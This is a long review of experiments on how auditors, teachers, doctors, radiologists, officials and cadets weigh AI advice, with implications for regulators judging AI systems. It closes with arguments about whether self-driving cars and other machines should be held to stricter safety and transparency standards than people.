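An auditor might also care what kind of algorithm the tool uses. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) compared a static algorithm, whose method stays fixed, with a learning algorithm, which adapts to new information. In the first experiment, 100 auditors assessed an oil and gas company that had reduced the stated value of a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's algorithm suggested a further reduction of $10.5 million. The patent's value depended on the future price of natural gas, and the auditors saw price forecasts that either agreed fairly well or diverged widely.

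| Gas price forecasts | Average adjustment, static algorithm | Average adjustment, learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly certain | $6.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Very uncertain | $5.0 million | $6.6 million |

Auditors relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one when the future was uncertain, but not when it was fairly predictable. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, in which 145 people with business degrees estimated the patent's value before receiving an algorithm's advice. The weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning algorithm and 0.63 for the static one under high uncertainty, and 0.62 and 0.64 under low uncertainty. By a two-sided test, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Each result is weak by itself, but their agreement makes them more believable.

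Participants had no evidence that the learning algorithm they preferred was more accurate. They read only that it could "adapt and improve over time", which comes close to telling them that it is better. Their preference is still understandable, since a fixed method may cope badly when conditions change. In Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an account from the University of Illinois business school, Ulla says that a firm's description of its system can significantly influence how much people rely on it. This helps a firm whose system is good, but a firm could also make auditors rely more on a bad system by describing it well. An algorithm's track record is also less informative if the algorithm keeps changing, just as it is after a software update.

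Auditors who had the static algorithm were also more lenient when the forecasts diverged, proposing about $1.8 million less, though this difference could be due to chance. Managers have the most freedom to choose a flattering estimate when uncertainty is high, so that is a bad time for auditors to disregard evidence against it.

### Reflecting on one's own strengths

Some auditors may discount AI because it makes them feel less valuable. Audit firms have been telling their staff to learn data analysis and AI, which many experienced auditors consider their weakest skills. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feeling less valuable affects how auditors treat a specialist's advice.

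The researchers ran two experiments with experienced auditors recruited through major firms in the Netherlands. According to Moone's *Study* (2026), another University of Illinois account, the auditors worked in person with pen and paper, which reduced distractions. Before the audit case, some wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. The auditors believed this exercise was unrelated to the case.

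The case concerned a discount rate, the percentage that converts future income into a value today. Management had proposed a rate that favored the company, and the specialist pointed this out. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, and only how heavily the advice relied on AI varied. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), an article by the same researchers, reports that auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the advice when it relied more on AI, and considered the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strengths did not give the advice less weight when it relied more on AI.

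The second experiment added a group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did, so reflecting on strengths had a benefit beyond avoiding the harm of dwelling on weaknesses. Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors' defensiveness had weakened their scepticism, because discounting the specialist meant accepting management's aggressive figure. This supports the earlier evidence that auditors' distrust of a tool can benefit the company they audit.

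But the specialist's advice was good in every version, so relying on it more was always an improvement. Like the messages that repair trust, the exercise may make people more accepting of any advice, good or bad.

### Why auditors discount AI

The simplest explanation is that auditors find AI less credible. In the bank experiment, they considered the AI and the human specialist equally objective and about equally approved by their firm, but they were significantly more worried about the AI's expertise. *Complex Estimates* concludes that credibility doesn't explain the results, because whether the source was AI or human still mattered more with market data after controlling for these ratings. But controlling for them also reduced the variation due to the source by about two-thirds, so doubts about expertise may explain much of the overall gap between the AI and the human specialist.

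However, auditors gave those ratings after choosing an adjustment, and may have doubted the AI partly to justify that choice. In the Dutch experiments, auditors who felt inadequate saw the same specialist as less competent, which suggests that perceived credibility partly depends on how auditors feel about themselves. The managers in the insurance case discounted the AI after a brief report even though they considered it at least as well approved as the human specialist.

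Another possible cause is that auditors have to justify their decisions to supervisors, regulators and the company itself. But in the patent experiment, auditors preferred a learning algorithm to a static one when the forecasts were uncertain. If having to justify decisions made them avoid AI in general, they should have preferred the static one, because its consistent method is easier to document. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked members of the public to value a house, either to decide whether to sell it or to report its value on a loan application. Those reporting the value relied more on an algorithm, apparently because algorithms seem objective.

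The pressure to justify a decision may instead lead auditors to favour whichever evidence is easiest to defend. Market data are easier to defend than a loan officer's opinion, and an AI that lists its reasons is easier to defend than one that doesn't. This would explain why auditors deferred to management's market data and why they relied more on the AI when it gave a detailed report. Known errors may make a machine harder to defend. In the house experiment, when people had to report the value, telling them that an adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased their reliance on a human more than on an algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which auditors discounted AI more heavily than human specialists after hearing second-hand about specialists' errors. But none of the experiments varied how much an auditor had to justify, so this explanation is a guess.

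Auditors in the bank experiment also thought management would be harder to convince with evidence from an AI. Allowing for this belief didn't change the results. The belief may also be too pessimistic. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives judged a patent's value after seeing an auditor's estimate. Cassandra Estep, one of the researchers, told Emory Business that in one situation the executives were willing to accept the auditors' adjustments, though this was arguably against their interests.

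The threat to auditors' professional standing is the explanation with the best direct support, because Peecher and colleagues changed how auditors felt about their skills and saw their reliance change. But it can't be the only one. Auditors relied more on an AI that explained its forecast in detail, even though such an AI should threaten a valuation expert at least as much as one that doesn't. Also, the specialist in the Dutch experiments was a person who used AI, and auditors may react differently to a system that replaces the specialist.

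Unfamiliarity with AI may matter too. Only 4% of the auditors in the bank experiment had worked with AI on an audit, and 18% of the managers in the insurance experiment had any experience with it. Many more will have used it since, and meta-analyses suggest that aversion has declined over time, so the size of the gap in the bank experiment is a poor guide to how auditors behave now. But auditors still have reservations. The article by Peecher and colleagues cites a recent survey in which 88% of auditors thought that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement.

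### When AI is the thing under review

In all these experiments, the AI was the auditor's own tool, and none asked auditors to judge a company's AI, such as a bank's model for predicting loan defaults. The experiments also used a single imaginary case in which the tool always objected to management's figure, so they can't measure whether auditors tell good AI evidence from bad. Companies also pay their own auditors, which may make auditors more inclined than government officials to accept management's view.

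A safety assessor may meet AI in both roles at once, as when she uses one model to look for dangerous behaviour in another. General suspicion of AI would make her doubt the model under review, which is strict, but also doubt the tool's warnings about it, which is lenient. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose one evaluator starts out 90% sure that a model is acceptable and thinks her tool is six times as likely to give a warning if the model is unacceptable than if it is acceptable. After a warning, she is 60% sure that the model is acceptable. A more suspicious colleague starts out only 80% sure, but thinks a warning is only twice as likely if the model is unacceptable. After the same warning, the colleague's odds fall from 80:20 to 80:40, which leaves the colleague 67% sure that the model is acceptable.

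## How officials, inspectors and clinicians check AI output

In experiments, auditors gave an AI's evidence less weight than a human specialist's, but not all professionals who check AI output do the same. Greek teachers deferred to an AI more than to a colleague when its marking was harsh. Danish doctors gave an AI less weight than an equally accurate urine test, and Dutch civil servants treated an algorithm much like a human expert. It isn't obvious which of these groups regulators resemble.

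### Teachers who checked a wrong score

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, to review a score already given to a student's work. The score was always 5 out of 10 and always wrong. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given it, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

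A list showed the teachers which of the student's five answers were right. If four were right, the fair score was 8, so a 5 was too harsh. If only one was right, the fair score was 2, so a 5 was too lenient. Each teacher saw one case and entered the score they thought the work deserved. The table gives the average distance between that score and the fair one:

| | Original score from a colleague | Original score from an AI |
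|---|---|---|
| Original score 3 points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Original score 3 points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh scores was 22% larger when the score came from an AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The adjusted difference is 0.3 points, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%.

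The AI label matters less here than the teachers' general failure to correct the score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so even when a colleague had made the error, nearly half of a harsh one and almost two-thirds of a lenient one remained. Some of this error is ordinary disagreement about marking, but the teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers, and many still seem to have started from the 5 and adjusted it too little.

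The AI label made no clear difference for lenient scores, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. An analysis of both kinds of error together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters. It found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that teachers defer to a harsh AI because people read strictness as competence. The published analysis attributes 73% of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper: teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the score was harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a score, so the ratings may reflect the choice instead of explaining it. As far as the experiment can show,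 the deference seems real, but its cause is unclear.

On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, and they doubted that it was ethical. Yet they corrected the AI's harsh scores less than a colleague's. A trust questionnaire would have classed many of them as sceptics, and so would not have predicted this behaviour.

Deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as a warning about the people most likely to adopt AI early. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

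An evaluator who spot-checks one model's grades of another's answers is doing much the same job as these teachers. If she behaves as they did, she will let too many harsh grades stand and so judge the model under review too strictly. She will also miss many lenient grades, which are usually more dangerous in safety work. But the experiment can't show whether the teachers who corrected the most scores were good at spotting errors or just inclined to change scores, because every score in it was wrong.

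### Doctors with two equally accurate tests

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) surveyed 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The doctors read descriptions of six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and estimated again.

Some doctors received the result of a dipstick, a urine test strip they use routinely, while others received a prediction from an AI tool that analysed the patient's medical records. Both groups read that their test detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 60% of patients who don't have one.

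Those two percentages determine how far a result should move a doctor. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%). A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it is the more informative of the two. The table shows what should happen to a doctor who starts at 50%, and what did happen according to the response rates that Huang and colleagues estimated:

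| | Chance of infection after a positive result | Chance of infection after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer by Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors with the AI | 65% | 35% |

Doctors weighed the dipstick results almost perfectly. They also gave the AI's positive results nearly the right weight, but gave its negative results only about half the weight they should have. The dipstick changed their estimates by 18 percentage points on average, and the AI by 11.

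The averages combine doctors who largely ignored the AI with doctors who used it. About 34% of those with the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The doctors who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others responded to a positive dipstick, but they still gave its negative results too little weight. This affected treatment, as doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

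Huang and colleagues think training explains the difference. Medical schools teach that a negative result on this kind of dipstick is good at ruling out infection. Nobody had taught the doctors a similar rule for the AI, and they did not work one out from the error rates they were given. Regulators may have the same difficulty with new kinds of test for AI systems, even when they are given correct error rates.

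Some of the doctors' caution may have been reasonable, because they had used dipsticks for years but had only the researchers' word that the imaginary AI was accurate. One wrote, "I don't trust its validity", a fair comment on a tool one has never seen working. But general disbelief should lead doctors to discount positive and negative results equally, and the doctors who used the AI didn't do that.

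Another part of the survey makes it unlikely that doctors discounted the AI to avoid counting the same facts about the patient twice. Doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some were told, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These doctors should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than doctors whose two results were separate, but they changed them just as much.

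### Radiologists who counted evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the same mistake in a more realistic experiment. They paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined opinion of five senior specialists as the right answer, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

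By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but that can't explain the harm, because someone who underweights useful new information should still do better than someone without it. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

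Suppose a radiologist thinks there is an even chance that a patient has pneumonia. She then notices a shadow that is three times as likely to appear in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, so her estimate should rise to 75%. The AI then flags the same shadow. If the flag is based only on that shadow, she should stay at 75%, but if she treats it as new evidence of equal strength, she will go to 90%. Even if she gives the flag half that weight, she will reach 84%, which is still too high.

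A radiologist who gave the AI more weight without noticing the overlap would do better on some scans and worse on others, which complicates the usual advice to trust AI more or trust it less. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes.

### Officials who kept to their own judgement

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when other evidence contradicts it. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

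The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They may therefore have been unusually wary of algorithms. But the two experiments with other participants also found no automation bias, so the scandal probably doesn't fully explain its absence among the civil servants.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the AI's reasoning had no effect on their trust. This selectivity protects against some bad advice, but an officer who follows only the advice she already agrees with will make the same decisions she would have made without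 the system.

The clearest evidence from real official decisions comes from restaurant inspections. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues studied a city department whose inspectors normally chose which restaurants to visit. For four two-week periods, the department gave them lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms: an average of each restaurant's past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp.

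The algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose, and the simple average did nearly as well as the machine-learning model. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that inspectors had good reasons for this, such as shorter journeys, overdue inspections or more serious violations. They could count violations only at restaurants that inspectors visited, but found little evidence that this explains the whole difference in violations.

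The department didn't tell inspectors that an algorithm had made the suggestions, so this result doesn't show algorithm aversion. The inspectors seem to have rejected suggestions that conflicted with their own rules of thumb, and might well have treated a colleague's list the same way.

### Soldiers and cadets

Evidence from military studies is similarly mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This could reflect prejudice against machines, or a stricter threshold when a mistake would kill more civilians.

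*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then heard advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

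Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of easy rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it roughly 8% of the time and the public 18%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. The public responded to neither description.

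Military education may have made the cadets better calibrated, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. The gap in calibration remained after adjusting for practice scores. The comparison has other weaknesses, because the cadets took part in 2025, while the public answered a 2022 survey covering nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

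The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that cadets are just as averse to algorithms as other people. It seems to count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including those whose first answer was already right. Only half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds means that people kept their answer about nine times in ten when the AI was right, and many of them presumably had nothing to correct.

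### From these experiments to regulators

People who cite this research in debates about regulation often rely on an argument like this:

1. People misjudge algorithms in a regular way.
2. Professionals share the pattern.
3. Approving a system resembles following its advice.
4. Institutions do not cancel individual error.

If all four premises hold, regulators probably misjudge learned systems in the same way as participants in experiments.

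People often abandon a model after watching it make mistakes, though they don't distrust algorithms in general.

Professionals also vary in how much weight they give AI. Auditors and Danish doctors gave it less weight than a human or a familiar test, Greek teachers gave it more when it was harsh, and Dutch civil servants and West Point cadets gave it about the same. A writer could therefore pick from these results to argue either that regulators are too suspicious of AI or that they trust it too much.

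Professionals do seem to share two other habits, staying close to whatever judgement they start from and counting overlapping evidence twice. Danish doctors recorded their own estimate before seeing the AI's result, and a third of them hardly changed it. Teachers saw the 5 out of 10 first and adjusted too little from it. Auditors started from management's figure. If the starting point matters this much, a regulator who begins with the company's file may end up too close to the company's view, while one who begins by presuming the system is unsafe may be too hard to persuade. This is a guess from comparing separate experiments, and it doesn't explain why the AI label pushed doctors and teachers in opposite directions.

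### Whether approving a system is like taking its advice

The third premise is the weakest. A doctor who receives an AI's result already has an opinion about the patient, and much of what looks like distrust of AI may be attachment to that opinion. The official who decides whether to license the AI has no diagnosis of her own, and must judge whether the stated error rates are right and will hold in ordinary clinics.

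A safety assessor also has more time and better information than the participants in these studies. The Danish doctors spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey, and the Greek teachers about seven. The cadets' results give some reason to hope that professionals respond sensibly to evidence about testing. But the cadets had only one sentence of such evidence, and the systems described as having had "extensive testing" were no more accurate in the experiment than the others.

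The premise is much stronger when an assessor uses AI output as evidence, because she is then following advice in the ordinary sense. The studies of doctors and radiologists also apply to any assessor who combines several reports, whether or not an AI wrote them. Suppose a company and an outside evaluator both test an X-ray program on the same thousand scans. A regulator is at first 50% sure that the program is acceptable and needs to be 90% sure to approve it. Both reports are favourable, and a favourable report is four times as likely if the program is acceptable as if it isn't. She would be 94% sure and should approve if the reports were independent, but she should be only 80% sure and wait if the second adds nothing to the first.

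Counting evidence twice makes an assessor too confident in the conclusion it supports, not stricter or more lenient in general. For example, two overlapping bad reports would lead her to refuse too readily.

### Whether institutions cancel individual error

A regulator's decision usually passes through several people, and how much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistake. Suppose each of five reviewers underrates a system by 10 points on average, with an additional random error of about 15 points. Averaging their ratings cuts the random error to about 7 points but leaves the shared 10-point error unchanged. If reviewers underrate a system because they all react badly to the same crash video, adding more reviewers who react the same way won't correct the error.

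Accountability may reduce or increase over-reliance on AI. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes the opposite worry, that officials will over-rely on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from its advice. The Danish survey can't show which effect applies to regulators. None of the doctors mentioned liability, probably because Denmark rarely holds individual doctors liable for injuries to patients.

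In the restaurant study, the department had better predictions but lost much of the benefit by letting inspectors overrule them. Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable discretion. A fixed statistical standard, such as a drug regulator might use, leaves less room for a reviewer's attitude to algorithms to affect the decision, although the standard itself may be wrong.

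Institutions can also go wrong even when their staff show no bias. The Dutch civil servants in the experiment didn't defer to algorithms, but Dutch authorities had just been through a scandal over relying on one. Rules, deadlines and software can commit an agency to a system before any official can question it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should study officials' cognitive biases together with the organisations where those officials work.

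The argument therefore gives reason to expect that regulators will revise their initial views too little, count overlapping evidence twice and miss errors in AI-generated assessments, but it doesn't establish that they are too strict or too lenient with AI. None of these studies asked officials to approve or refuse a system. A direct test would be to give reviewers at a real agency the original files, with names removed, on systems whose later safety records are known, and see which systems they approve.

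## Whether a machine should have to be safer than a person

Scoring regulators on such a test would require first deciding how safe a system must be to be acceptable. For a driverless car or a program that reads X-rays, the obvious comparison is the person who does the job now, but many people want machines to do better than that. A double standard means requiring more of a machine than of a person doing the same job.

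A machine may be held to a higher standard than a person on safety, such as fewer crashes per mile, or on transparency, meaning how well people can find out why it made a decision. Each standard needs its own argument, because a car could be far safer than any human driver even if nobody could explain its decisions, and a bank's program could list its reasons and still lend badly.

Whether Britain holds self-driving cars to a double standard depends on which human drivers we compare them with. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and using them must make the roads safer overall, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that courts and officials already judge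 human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard, so in law the car faces the same test as a person. But many licensed drivers fall short of that standard, so the rule is a double standard if we compare the cars with drivers as they are. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that society tolerates such drivers because strict standards of eyesight and skill would keep too many people from driving.

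### How much safer people want cars to be

The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019; published online in 2018), which concluded that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the survey, 499 residents of Tianjin, China, read a series of risks, such as one road death per 10,000 people per year, and rated each between "never accept" and "fully accept". Half of them judged human-driven cars and half judged self-driving cars. The researchers calculated the multiple from these answers. They estimated the risk that the same share of people would accept from each kind of car, then divided the figure for human-driven cars by the figure for self-driving cars.

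Liu, Wang and Vincent report in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that half of the Chinese participants would accept about 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. Among 549 people in South Korea, the figures were 10 for human drivers and 2.2 for self-driving cars.

The survey is decent evidence that people are stricter with machines than with human drivers, but it doesn't reliably show how safe a self-driving car must be. China's actual traffic death rate was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times what half of the participants would accept from human drivers, so their answers, taken literally, would make ordinary driving unacceptable. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, misreads the multiple as a cut of 75–80% in current deaths. A car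 that cut deaths by 80% would still cause about 38 per million, some 75 times what half of the participants would accept from self-driving cars.

People demand that self-driving cars be safer than the average driver partly because they think highly of their own driving, according to *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). In the first study, 1,745 Americans gave the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving higher demanded safer cars.

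That scale didn't let anyone rate themselves worse than average, so a second study, with 896 people, used percentiles. The median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans, and self-rating was again linked to demand.

The third study tested whether rating themselves highly makes people demand more safety. Half of its 1,925 participants first read about people's tendency to think themselves better than average. They then rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for everyone else. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. High self-ratings therefore seem to explain some of the safety people demand from a human driver, but this experiment gives little reason to think they explain what people demand from a self-driving car. The earlier link between self-ratings and demands may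 partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale.

People want most of the extra safety they ask of a self-driving car from a human driver too. On average, participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. That puts the car 29 percentage points above a typical driver and the human 18 points above, so the double standard accounts for only 11 of the 29 points.

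*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most US drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they perceived their own driving to be, even before allowing the cars on public roads. That decision is different from choosing to ride in one.

Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk from the car less acceptable. Lower trust in the car's driving statistically accounted for this difference, but fear did not. Many of the students probably didn't believe the car was as safe as they had been told, so part of what looks like a stricter standard for machines may be doubt about the evidence.

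People also think that human drivers are safer than they are. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey of 1,000 people in the UK, who guessed on average that 11,402 people died or suffered serious injuries on the country's roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711. About 37% said they would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a competent and careful driver, and about 75% said they would use one that was much safer. An assessor who underestimated human crashes this badly would set her approval threshold too high.

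Medical staff can also accept fewer errors from AI than from people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI program misread its first patient's knee X-ray. The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis, but in only 6.8% of the AI's. In earlier research, human readers had erred 10–14% of the time and the program 13%. The staff's limit for people was therefore roughly in line with human performance, but the program exceeded their limit for AI even though it erred about as often as people did.

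Patients in another study showed no such gap. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 people, most of them with an eye disease, rank imaginary services for reading retinal scans. The error rate and whether anyone checked the result each mattered about three times as much as whether the first reader was a human or an AI, and the average preference for a human was close to zero. The participants were volunteers, and more than half of those who responded didn't finish, so the sample may be unusually comfortable with AI. Still, the double standard may shrink when people compare whole services with stated error rates instead of setting an error limit for each kind of reader.

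### Whether machines should be more transparent than people

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object that no person meets that standard.

People can give reasons for what they do, but they often don't know what really moved them and make up the reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide largely on whether she likes the applicant. Judges aren't much better. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. We still accept a few sentences of reasons from a judge, without an account of what happened in the judge's brain, because that is usually enough for practical purposes.

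Zerilli and colleagues therefore think machines should give the same kind of explanation as people do. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of the underlying mechanism. For example, an insurer's program might tell a customer that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. More important decisions call for more scrutiny, but they think this applies equally to people and machines.

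Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for a double standard. The first starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the stabilising software, which relied heavily on that one sensor, pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design depended on a single sensor, not that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. They can discover this kind of fact about software far more often than about a brain, and they can also change the software's design. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for their algorithms than for one another, and should normally demand more of the algorithms.

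Their second argument is that some systems have nothing resembling a belief to report. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³, where each x is the colour of a pixel. Nobody can translate that into a belief about dogs. Other software can produce a simpler approximation, but it may not match what the network does, so people can only inspect the design. This argument is weaker than the first, because someone who can't interpret the formula learns little from reading it.

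Both sides have a point, because people need explanations for different purposes. A rejected borrower needs reasons she can contest or act on, and Zerilli's standard seems adequate for that. A safety assessor has to predict failures that haven't happened yet, so she has a much better case for seeing the design.

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attacks the logic of Zerilli's argument, which has this form:

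1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent.

Hill doesn't dispute the first premise but rejects the second. Two decision makers may be equally opaque, yet the hidden processes in one may be much worse. Those processes are similar from person to person, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems differ widely in their data and goals, and they change fast. A biased loan officer will be biased in familiar ways, whereas an AI may develop new kinds of bias and new ways of concealing them. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even if people are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues believe.

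An examiner learns less about a machine than about a person from the same half-hour driving test. Half an hour on the road is very little evidence, but the examiner also knows a great deal about people, including that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat will stop for one in a yellow coat. Nobody can take that for granted with a new vision system.

Hill denies that this is a double standard. In Hill's view, we should be just as wary of a new kind of human whose hidden processes varied and changed as much as an AI's, and we could relax about an AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time.

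### One flaw in every car

The reasons for demanding more safety from a machine also depend on facts that can change. When testing these reasons, it helps to separate how safe the machine must be from the assessor's approval threshold, which is how sure she must be that the machine is that safe.

A careless driver endangers the people nearby, but a software fault may be in every car of the same model. Two participants in a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, had a similar worry about breast screening. They thought that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, whereas an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic.

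A larger fleet doesn't by itself raise the approval threshold, because it multiplies the harm of a bad system and the benefit of a good one equally. Zerilli and colleagues add that some human decisions, such as those of a supreme court, also affect millions of people.

Shared faults matter if many crashes at once are worse than the same number spread out, for example because hospitals can't cope. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes a year in some city. A driverless fleet would also average 100 if it caused 60 separate crashes a year and had a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes 4,000 at once. If each simultaneous crash counts double, the fleet does as much harm as 140 separate crashes. To do no more harm than human drivers, it would have to be 1.4 times as safe as them, measured by average number of crashes. Requiring it to be four times as safe would make sense only if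 each simultaneous crash counted as much as 8.5 separate ones.

This reason does not apply if the operator can spot a shared fault and stop the cars before it does much damage. It is also weak while the fleet is small. A shared design also has the advantage that one correction can reach every car, whereas human drivers cannot all be retrained quickly.

### Thin evidence

We know roughly how often people crash, but a new self-driving car has a short record. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, a US research institute, that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how much safer the cars are, and more if the improvement is small.

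A short record justifies a margin between the safety an assessor measures and the safety she needs. Suppose she wants a record so good that a car no safer than human drivers would achieve it less than 5% of the time. If crashes are independent, the margin depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes expected from human drivers | Most the car may have | Measured safety required |
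|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 times as safe |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 times as safe |
| 100 | 83 | 1.2 times as safe |
| 1,000 | 947 | 1.06 times as safe |

The public's demand that the car be four to five times as safe as a person is about right in the first row of the table and far too strict in the last. In every row, the car's actual safety need not be much better than a person's, because the extra margin only guards against the car seeming safer than it is by luck.

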